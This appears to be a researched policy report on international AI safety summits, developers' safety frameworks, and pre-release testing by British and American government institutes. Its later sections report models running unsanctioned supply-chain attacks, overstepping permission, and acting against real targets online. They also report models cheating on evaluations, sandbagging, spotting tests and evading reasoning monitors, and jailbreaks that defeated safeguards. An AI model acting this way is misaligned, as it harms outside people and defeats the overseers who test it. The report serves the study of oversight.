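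The United States supported the text but opposed international rules. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation. He urged other countries to adopt AI quickly and to build on American technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists ways to help them do so, including new financing and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps. The only item close to safety is a project on secure standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

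The company commitments show the change of emphasis most clearly. Seven foreign companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made them alongside four Indian ones, according to The Asia Group, a consultancy. The companies promised to improve how they measure AI's economic use and to evaluate their models across languages and cultures. TIME noted that the commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk.

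Evaluation in more languages could still make models safer, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. The ministers in Seoul had asked for testing methods that took account of linguistic diversity. The effect of the New Delhi promise will depend on what companies test for in those languages, and the commitments do not require tests for weapons or loss of control.

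### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* has lasted longer than most of the summits' other safety work. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a study of the science of AI safety, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it. He and his colleagues published an interim version before the Seoul summit and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

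More than 30 people write the report, and staff at Britain's AI Security Institute help to run the project. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior scientific advisers, campaign groups, companies and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated panel members. The writers decide which comments to accept, and no government has to endorse the result. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition, so the leading developers know what is in it.

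Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. Several had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But testing before release had become less reliable, since models could more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Governments risked entrenching ineffective measures if they acted early and leaving people exposed if they waited for firm evidence.

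There is some evidence that lawmakers have used the international report. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, summarise a private discussion among policy specialists that covered the incident-reporting rules in California's Senate Bill 53. Those rules draw on the report and on a study the state commissioned. California passed the law in September 2025, so it must have used the report's first edition. Participants also recognised the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk in Chinese AI law. They spoke anonymously, however, and the shared categories are weak evidence of influence because Chinese officials could have taken them from elsewhere.

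No comparable example is publicly known for a developer. The companies that added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 did so after their own tests, and the International AI Safety Report recorded those decisions afterwards. The report's effect on its hosts has also been limited. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian technology minister, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 edition that capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments were practical ways to prevent serious failures, but the company commitments he announced later that month included neither.

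### The UN's dialogue in Geneva

The United Nations opened a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. The Paris signatories had promised to help start it. The UN also has its own 40-member scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. Like the international report, the panel makes no policy recommendations.

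Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues record no new promise from developers about severe risks.

Some of the specialists in Tanner and colleagues' discussion thought the UN session in Geneva was the first real opportunity for poorer countries to influence how the world governs AI. Others found the talks abstract. The UN will hold a second session in New York in May 2027, and its General Assembly has not yet authorised any after that. Tanner and colleagues give no date or host for a fifth summit in the Bletchley series.

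### Wider participation and weaker pressure

Bletchley's narrow focus left most of the world's governments with no say in a discussion of risks that would reach their citizens too, and it would have been hard to get other countries to adopt rules written only by rich ones. The number of countries signing rose from 28 to 86 in a little over two years. The UN submissions suggest that the newcomers wanted help using AI more than they wanted new demands on developers, so including them was bound to change the summits' subject to some extent. Supporters of the broader agenda can also fairly point out that China signed in Paris and New Delhi after staying out of the Seoul agreements.

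But the later texts drew those signatures partly because they required less. The United States could endorse the New Delhi declaration and reject global governance in the same week because the declaration was not binding. The summits also became much less useful as deadlines. In 2023 and 2024, developers knew they would have to show governments a document by a certain date. The New Delhi commitments included no such requirement for severe risks, and governments did not produce the thresholds they had planned in Seoul.

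Broader participation explains at most part of the loss. At Seoul, ministers from almost as many countries as had come to Bletchley, including India, Kenya and Indonesia, agreed on the thresholds plan. The biggest change between Seoul and Paris was in the American government, and Vance would have raised the same objections at a smaller summit. The stronger case is that the summits weakened the pressure on developers over their safety practices, though much of the responsibility lies with the American government rather than the countries that joined later.

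## Did the Seoul commitments spread safety frameworks?

The Seoul commitments did spread safety frameworks, at least as published documents. Three developers had one before the summit in May 2024. Twelve had one by March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline the companies accepted, and the number then stopped rising. Most of the frameworks are vague on the most important points, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is following its own framework.

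### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the commitments in May 2024. Four more (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) joined later, bringing the total to twenty. The UK government was still adding names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

The companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its eight numbered paragraphs are grouped under three outcomes: companies are to manage the risks of their frontier models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be open about it.

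Five of the eight paragraphs cover risk management. The companies promised to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of when a model would pose such a risk. They would also describe their safeguards and what they would do if a model reached a threshold. If they could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it. This went well beyond the White House promises, which did not tie any action to a bad test result.

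The companies promised to assign roles and resources to the work so that they could be held accountable for it. They also promised to report publicly on their progress, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They would share more with their home governments, and publish their reasons if they changed their approach. They also reaffirmed their commitment to eight practices that closely follow the White House list, from red-teaming to using AI on the world's greatest challenges.

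Each company could still decide what level of risk counted as intolerable. The thresholds were supposed to reflect advice from "trusted actors", including governments where appropriate, and to fit any relevant international agreements. But the ministers at Seoul never produced the common thresholds they had planned, so companies had little to align their own with. In principle, a company could have set its threshold so high that no model would reach it for years.

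The Seoul commitments set only one firm deadline, which required companies to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* exempted developers that had already published one.

*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the promise as close to the best one available. But its author worried that almost nobody was checking what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them, and thought people might not notice if a company published a basically meaningless framework.

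### Who published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which signatories have and have not published a framework. The table below combines that list with METR's comparison of the risks each framework covers. It also draws on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which reviewed nine developers using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Signatory | Framework first published | Does it address severe risks? |
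|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes: weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| Google | May 2024, before the summit | Yes: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| Naver | 2024 | Yes: loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons |
| Magic (joined later) | 2024 | Yes: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, self-replication |
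| Meta | February 2025 | Yes: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks; loss of control since April 2026 |
| G42 | February 2025 | Yes: biological threats, cyberattacks |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes: weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes: weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Yes: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
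| Nvidia (joined later) | By March 2025 | Yes, alongside lesser risks such as discrimination |
| Cohere | By March 2025 | Barely: malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory or insecure output |
| IBM | None | No: a summary of its existing AI governance |
| Samsung | None that METR counts | No: a framework for AI that runs on devices |
| Mistral | None by June 2026 | – |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | None by June 2026 | – |
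| Inflection | None by December 2025 | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None by December 2025 | – |
| 01.AI (joined later) | None by December 2025 | – |
| MiniMax (joined later) | None by December 2025 | – |

Twelve of the twenty signatories have therefore published a framework, and eleven of those frameworks deal mainly or partly with severe risks. METR's list from December 2025 is the latest to cover all twenty, so twelve is the best available figure for late 2026, although one of the smaller signatories could have published a framework since. Mistral may also have an unpublished framework, because it signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers send one to the European Commission's AI Office. Three of the six companies that have published nothing are Chinese and answer to a different government's expectations.

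The publication dates are good evidence that the deadline led companies to publish frameworks. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of companies with frameworks "more than doubled in 2025". METR had already listed the same twelve companies in March, so all of that growth came in the first three months of the year. Companies may also have been preparing for European rules that officials were then drafting, but those rules gave them no reason to publish in February. The commitments cannot explain the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which came before the summit.

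Some companies published a framework without meeting all of the Seoul commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the first sixteen signatories against every part of the commitments soon after the deadline. Most fell short, including Meta and xAI, which had both published documents, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). xAI's document was still a draft at the time, and the company published a full version in August 2025, six months late.

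Several developers have since revised their frameworks. Anthropic's current version, its ninth, took effect in July 2026, and Google DeepMind and Meta published new ones in April 2026.

### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows the usual sequence from risk to release decision. In August and September 2026, OpenAI publicly went through much of that sequence with a model called Astra.

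A developer begins by choosing the risk domains it will track. OpenAI's three are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. For each domain, staff write a threat model, an account of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves the threat model. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

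OpenAI sets two capability thresholds in each domain. A model reaches "High" if it would significantly increase an existing danger and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

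The developer then tests the model. Testers have to draw out everything it can do, or they could miss a dangerous ability. In early August, OpenAI's staff tested Astra for a few days, took expert advice, and concluded that they could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

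At the High threshold, OpenAI must have strong protections in place before it releases a model, and suitable security while it develops it. At the Critical threshold, it must also reduce the risk during development, whether or not it plans a release. This makes sense for a model with Astra's abilities, because a thief could misuse it, or the model could misbehave, before release.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's network access, and strengthened protection of its weights. It also set up automated monitors to read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, so that staff could interrupt dangerous activity. The monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI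 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The last step is the decision on release. By 1 September, further tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra met the Critical threshold, the company announced in *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI may still release such a model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group on whether the safeguards do so, a power the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove.

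By OpenAI's account, its framework changed what the company did with Astra before release, at some cost. But the threshold left a lot to judgement. The Future of Life Institute found no clear link between OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests, and the threshold's reference to "many" well-defended systems could mean five or fifty. An outsider with the same results might have decided that Astra crossed the threshold a month earlier, or that it never did. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by mid-August. The Seoul summit doesn't deserve much credit for what OpenAI did with Astra, since the company had published the first version of its framework five months before the summit (OpenAI, 2023).

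### What the frameworks have in common

METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025, checking each for nine elements. METR proposed such policies in 2023 and offers to help companies write them, so it is not neutral about their value, but it quotes the relevant passages so readers can check its counts.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 |
| Oversight inside or outside the company | 12 |
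| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

Every company's framework included oversight and regular updates, the elements that constrain a company least because it can promise them without ever having to give up a product. Several companies left out thresholds and halting conditions, which could force them to give one up.

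Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the end of 2025, these six companies were also the only ones of the twenty signatories to have written down conditions for halting both release and development, as the strongest Seoul promise requires. Amazon, Naver and xAI cover only release, Magic and Nvidia cover only development, and Cohere covers neither. Since the end of 2025, some of the leading developers have weakened their pause pledges.

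Three frameworks have no capability thresholds, but they may still keep the Seoul promise, which also allowed companies to define thresholds by estimated risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use a model.

Eleven of the frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, the most commonly included risk, and ten cover cyberattacks. Only about half cover the automation of AI research, which developers worry about because it could make every other danger arrive sooner.

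Developers agree much less about how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's starts at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, when the cause is a weapon of mass destruction or a terrorist cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A terrorist cyberattack that shut down a power grid and caused $5 billion in damage would therefore meet xAI's definition but fall far short of OpenAI's. Anthropic uses two definitions: its policy is mainly about existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, while a separate document written to comply with the law uses a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

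The thresholds also differ in their baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. Fixed baselines like these are useful because each new model would seem to add little danger if companies compared it with the best one already on sale, however dangerous models had become.

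A numerical threshold is not necessarily useful. METR noted that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, which are easy to check. But the Future of Life Institute found that xAI's figures were not tied to any particular threat scenario or safeguard, so a model could fail the test and it would be unclear what should happen next. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is better. The company will treat it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI were advancing twice as fast as before, probably because of automation. Deciding whether the threshold has been met still requires judgement, but outsiders could use evidence to argue about it.

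### How SaferAI scored them

METR recorded whether each element was present. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the non-profit SaferAI went further and scored how fully each company had committed itself. The researchers based 65 weighted criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They assessed all twelve frameworks against every criterion, and for each of the 780 results they published a score, the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

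The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best answer any of the twelve had given on each criterion.

| Dimension | What a good framework would do | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Look for known and unknown dangers and model how they lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
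| Risk analysis and evaluation | Set an acceptable level of risk and turn it into measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Specify safeguards in advance and check that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Say who decides, who checks and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

Median scores were highest for risk treatment and lowest for risk identification, but they were too close together for the ranking to mean much. The best results differed much more between areas. At least one company had a good answer to most of the governance questions, while no company did very well on risk analysis.

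Most companies scored close to zero on identifying dangers that nobody had listed in advance. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which is very close to the central commitment in the Seoul text. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. On loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they had ready.

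Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording made compliance hard to judge. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important actions, including pauses in development. A company that says it "may consider" a pause can meet that commitment without pausing. It was also often unclear who made the final decision. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards later, which leaves outsiders nothing to assess until the danger arrives. The governments had set a poor example, since "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight paragraphs of the Seoul commitments.

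The vagueness has begun to matter legally, because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and it is unclear what would count as a violation. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the current frameworks probably do more to help companies improve their own risk management than to help outsiders hold them to account. They also found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification, although the Seoul signatories had promised to publish their reasons for changes.

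The researchers acknowledge that their study has limits. They scored what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its framework contains. They checked whether a commitment was present but did not judge whether it would work. Different scorers might have read the same passage differently. A gap of a few points between two companies is therefore not very informative, but the low scores across all twelve are harder to dismiss.

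The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts reached a similar view in mid-2026. It gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C, and no other company did better. The two assessments are only partly independent, because the institute sorted its evidence under the same four headings as SaferAI.

### Is it fair to compare AI with aviation?

Developers can reasonably reply to these scores that nobody has data on AI-assisted bioweapons comparable to what airlines and nuclear operators have on their own risks. Those industries learned to manage risk over decades, largely by studying accidents, and they can estimate how often a part will fail because they have seen thousands fail. A developer that published a precise probability of catastrophe today would mostly be guessing, and it might then stick to a bad number because it had promised to. Anthropic similarly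 says in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough.

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a new field. But they doubt that AI developers can rely on learning from accidents as other industries did, because some possible harms would be irreversible. They also note that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying commitments its competitors had already made.

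The reply is much stronger for some criteria than for others. Measuring the risk from a frontier model is a hard scientific problem, and even the best answers combined scored only 39% on that dimension. But a young company can appoint a senior executive to oversee risk and set up internal audit without learning anything new about AI, by copying banks and airlines, which have long had both. Only Anthropic described such an executive role in detail, three others mentioned something similar, and the remaining eight scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

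### Are companies following their frameworks?

Much less evidence exists about what companies do with their frameworks than about what the documents contain. The Future of Life Institute reported in June 2026 that Anthropic and Meta had put most of their frameworks into practice, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still doing so. That information came at least partly from a survey of the companies, which xAI did not answer.

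The clearest public cases of a framework in use come from companies that already had one before Seoul. According to Bengio and colleagues, the three leading developers that added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Astra also belongs to OpenAI.

This comparison may favor the early adopters, because they also build some of the most capable models and so were likely to reach a threshold first. Companies like Naver or G42 may never have had a model dangerous enough to trigger their safeguards, and their frameworks could still work if they build one. But for most of the nine companies that published frameworks after the summit, there is so far no public example of a threshold changing a decision about a model.

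## How do government institutes test models, and what do developers fix?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart test leading models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and try to break the models' safeguards. They have found flaws that developers missed, and OpenAI and Anthropic have described fixing several. But AISI has no legal power to make developers hand over a model, and developers decide whether a bad result delays a release.

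### From taskforce to institute

The British government gave its Frontier AI Taskforce £100 million in 2023 and turned it into a permanent institute that November. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said the institute would test advanced models and inform policy but would not certify any model as safe.

The AI Security Institute says that by May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco. It now has over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who have built frontier models know where to look for faults, but the institute's independence then depends partly on how they view their former employers.

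In 2025 the institute said its budget was £66 million a year. The government has since announced much larger sums, but they cover more than AISI. The latest Budget, for example, set aside £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

In February 2025, ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and shifted its focus towards crime and national security and away from bias and free speech. Its remit still included loss of control. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told Parliament in a letter about the institute that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

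AISI is a directorate of a government department, not a regulator. In 2026, an MP told a minister that relying on voluntary commitments through AISI was insufficient. According to Westminster Brief, the minister answered that existing regulations apply to AI at the point of use and that a new Act gave the government powers over unregulated chatbots. Such rules come too late to help testers who want to see a model before anyone uses it. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful developers, and Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the government should now deliver it.

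The American government announced its own institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that specialises in measurement. In April 2024 the institute agreed with the British institute to test models jointly and to share findings and access. That August it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

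### How a test works

A test starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

The developer then provides access, and the version it provides determines what the testers can learn. To measure a model's abilities, they usually want its safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out. To measure the safeguards, they need a version with the protections the public will get. Testers may also receive an unfinished model, which the developer can still change. In November 2025, AISI reported on tests that included a pre-release snapshot of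 Claude Opus 4.5.

The time available also depends on when the developer shares the model. If it does so shortly before launch, testers have little time to discover what the model can do, and the developer's engineers have little time to fix anything.

AISI's first technical results, in May 2024, covered models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, their ability to act as agents, and the strength of their safeguards. AISI has since added other tests, including tests of whether a model would sabotage safety research. The simplest method is to ask a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. In harder tests, the model gets tools and a long task, such as breaking into a simulated network, or human experts try to defeat its safeguards.

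The testers report flaws to the developer privately so that it can fix them before criminals learn of them. Cybersecurity researchers have long handled software bugs this way, and in 2025 AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. AISI publishes some results but keeps details of its methods confidential, partly to prevent developers from preparing their models for the tests.

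The developer makes the final decision. It may delay the release, add a safeguard, or go ahead unchanged.

### The joint tests of 2024

The British and American institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and published their results on 19 November, four weeks after the release. In the American tests, the model solved 32.5% of 40 publicly available hacking exercises, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. It outscored the comparison models at improving other machine-learning models, averaging 57% against 48% for the best of them.

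The safeguard results were worse. The American team tried publicly available jailbreaks, and most of them worked. The British team also routinely got past the safeguards with a mix of public and private attacks. Both teams noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. Anthropic released the model despite this clear failure in government tests. The release was consistent with its safety framework, because the company had judged that the model's abilities fell below the level requiring stronger protections.

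The institutes published a similar report on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December 2024, about two weeks after OpenAI released the full version. It covered cyber, biological and software abilities. o1 solved 45% of the American hacking exercises, against 35% for the best comparison model, and the difference came from cryptography problems that no other tested model had solved. The testers cautioned that their time and resources were limited and that they might have found more with longer access.

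These reports are good evidence that governments tested models before deployment, which had still been in doubt that spring. They are much weaker evidence that the testing affected the two models, because neither report connects a finding to a change the developer made before release.

### A harder test in 2026

Two years later, AISI was testing models on whole computer networks. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's design had gone through a security review, and AISI had not planted a way in, so a model had to find an unplanned one.

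GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network on all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off.

A test with the safeguards off shows how much harm they have to prevent, but it doesn't measure how well they prevent it. A developer could respond to the result by strengthening the safeguards, restricting who may use the model, or keeping it private. To find out whether the public product is safe, an outsider would need a second test with the safeguards on.

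### GPT-6 Astra and the supply-chain attacks

AISI also tests what a model will do without being told to. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the institute gave the model a cybersecurity evaluation and watched whether it attacked anything outside the task. The concern came from several incidents that summer in which models doing ordinary cyber evaluations had attacked real targets, in some cases by tampering with a component that other people's programs rely on (a software supply chain attack).

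The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra with Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the entire scenario. Astra could send commands and messages as if it were online, but other models generated every response, so it could not damage a real system. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block unsanctioned attacks, were off. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), this let the testers measure what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

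Astra completed a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, although AISI ran fewer tests on it. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a typical run. Astra chose an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it and invented people to submit the code for review. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first to build trust, and in some runs it argued against reviewers who had correctly spotted the danger.

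Astra often asked for permission before attacking. The only reply it got was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that no human had written the message. A person in the same position would probably have understood that nobody had given permission.

The testers then took the ten scenarios most likely to produce an attack and told Astra explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Developers and their customers can use this finding immediately, since writing a clearer instruction takes almost no effort. But Astra still attacked outsiders in about one run in twelve despite the explicit warning, so it needs other controls as well.

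OpenAI went ahead with the release. Its *Path to Astra* had already named unauthorised action by the model as one of two dangers that the company's safeguards must cover. The public version runs with safeguards that AISI had switched off for the test. These may well block most such attacks, but they don't make the model less likely to attempt them.

OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives some of the underlying figures. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 of the more serious misbehaviour flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. This result and AISI's apparently contradictory one can both be right, because OpenAI averaged over a wide range of work in which serious misbehaviour was rare, whereas AISI concentrated on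 a situation likely to prompt cheating. A company that measured only the average would have missed what AISI found, which is a good reason to have a second tester.

### What developers have fixed

OpenAI and Anthropic published the fullest accounts of fixes in September 2025, when AISI also wrote about its work with the two companies. The companies' accounts describe five cases, or groups of cases, in which a developer changed something after a government finding.

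| Developer and tester | Flaw | Change | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI; American centre | An attacker could take over a session of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and impersonate that user on other websites | OpenAI repaired it within one business day | No result given |
| OpenAI; AISI | More than a dozen reports of ways round the safeguards against biological misuse | Changes to product settings and safeguards | Repeated rounds of testing, without a result for each flaw |
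| Anthropic; both institutes | Hidden text falsely claimed that a human had reviewed the request, which fooled the filters | Anthropic patched the filters | No separate result |
| Anthropic; both institutes | Users could disguise a harmful request by encoding it or swapping characters | Better detection of disguised text | No separate result |
| Anthropic; both institutes | A universal jailbreak, which works on many different harmful requests, got past standard detection | Anthropic redesigned the underlying safeguards | No separate result |

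All five cases name a flaw and a fix. Only OpenAI's work with AISI also describes retesting, and only in general terms, so none of the five gives outsiders a test showing that the named fix held. Companies can reasonably leave out the details of an attack for security, but reporting that testers tried again and failed would not help anyone repeat the attack.

The ChatGPT Agent case is the best evidence that a government institute changed a product. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were harmless because other defences would stop anyone from exploiting them. The American testers combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. Since OpenAI's staff had already misjudged the flaws, they would quite likely have lasted longer without the government team, though another outside tester might have found them eventually.

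The last Anthropic case suggests a deeper effect, because the company changed the design of its safeguards rather than just blocking one attack. However, it also had strong reasons of its own to improve them, and it used private testers too. The developers reported these cases themselves, so the sample probably leans towards problems they fixed quickly.

In December 2025, AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. Safeguards can evidently improve a great deal in a short time, although the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from government testing. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and in February 2026 it announced an automated method of producing them against the best-defended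 systems.

Ministers have made broader claims with less detail. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was among only a handful of organisations to have access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, and that they were "used to identify risks in advance". The statement doesn't include a specific risk or fix, so it can't be added to the five.

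### What a voluntary test can miss

AISI's own research supports the complaint that testers get too little time. Evaluators normally cap how much computing a model may use on a task. When AISI raised the caps, both the models' measured abilities and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve changed. Work with the security company Irregular produced similar evidence for cyber tasks. A rushed test, or one that allows little computing, will therefore tend to understate how dangerous a model is, and a criminal who runs the model for longer may get more out of it.

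The institutes can reduce this problem by continuing to test models after launch. AISI's collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic are ongoing, and the American centre broke into ChatGPT Agent after OpenAI had released it. AISI has also built a tool that keeps an evaluation running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are stable. But later testing can't replace early access if a model's weights are public, because nobody can recall them.

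A harder problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how the models act when they think nobody is watching. If so, a dangerous model could pass every test.

AISI has seen some of this awareness itself. It put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still inferred the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of the institute's research. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

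The Astra result has the same weakness, and the institute admits that the model may have detected the simulation. This could bias the figure in either direction. The model might have attacked less often to appear safe, or more often because it treated the targets as imaginary.

In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found evidence that such attacks do not occur only in simulations. Agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet, taking 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs of one security challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its classifiers disabled, took the other two. These models too may have thought they were in an exercise. AISI says it contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. In October, it described changes to the security of its testing and said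 that work remained.

For now, the institute is responding by studying how much testers can trust what a model shows. It has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that recent models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning and, when asked to, can better control what that reasoning reveals. Other methods cannot yet fully replace reading it. OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, and says it is still investigating.

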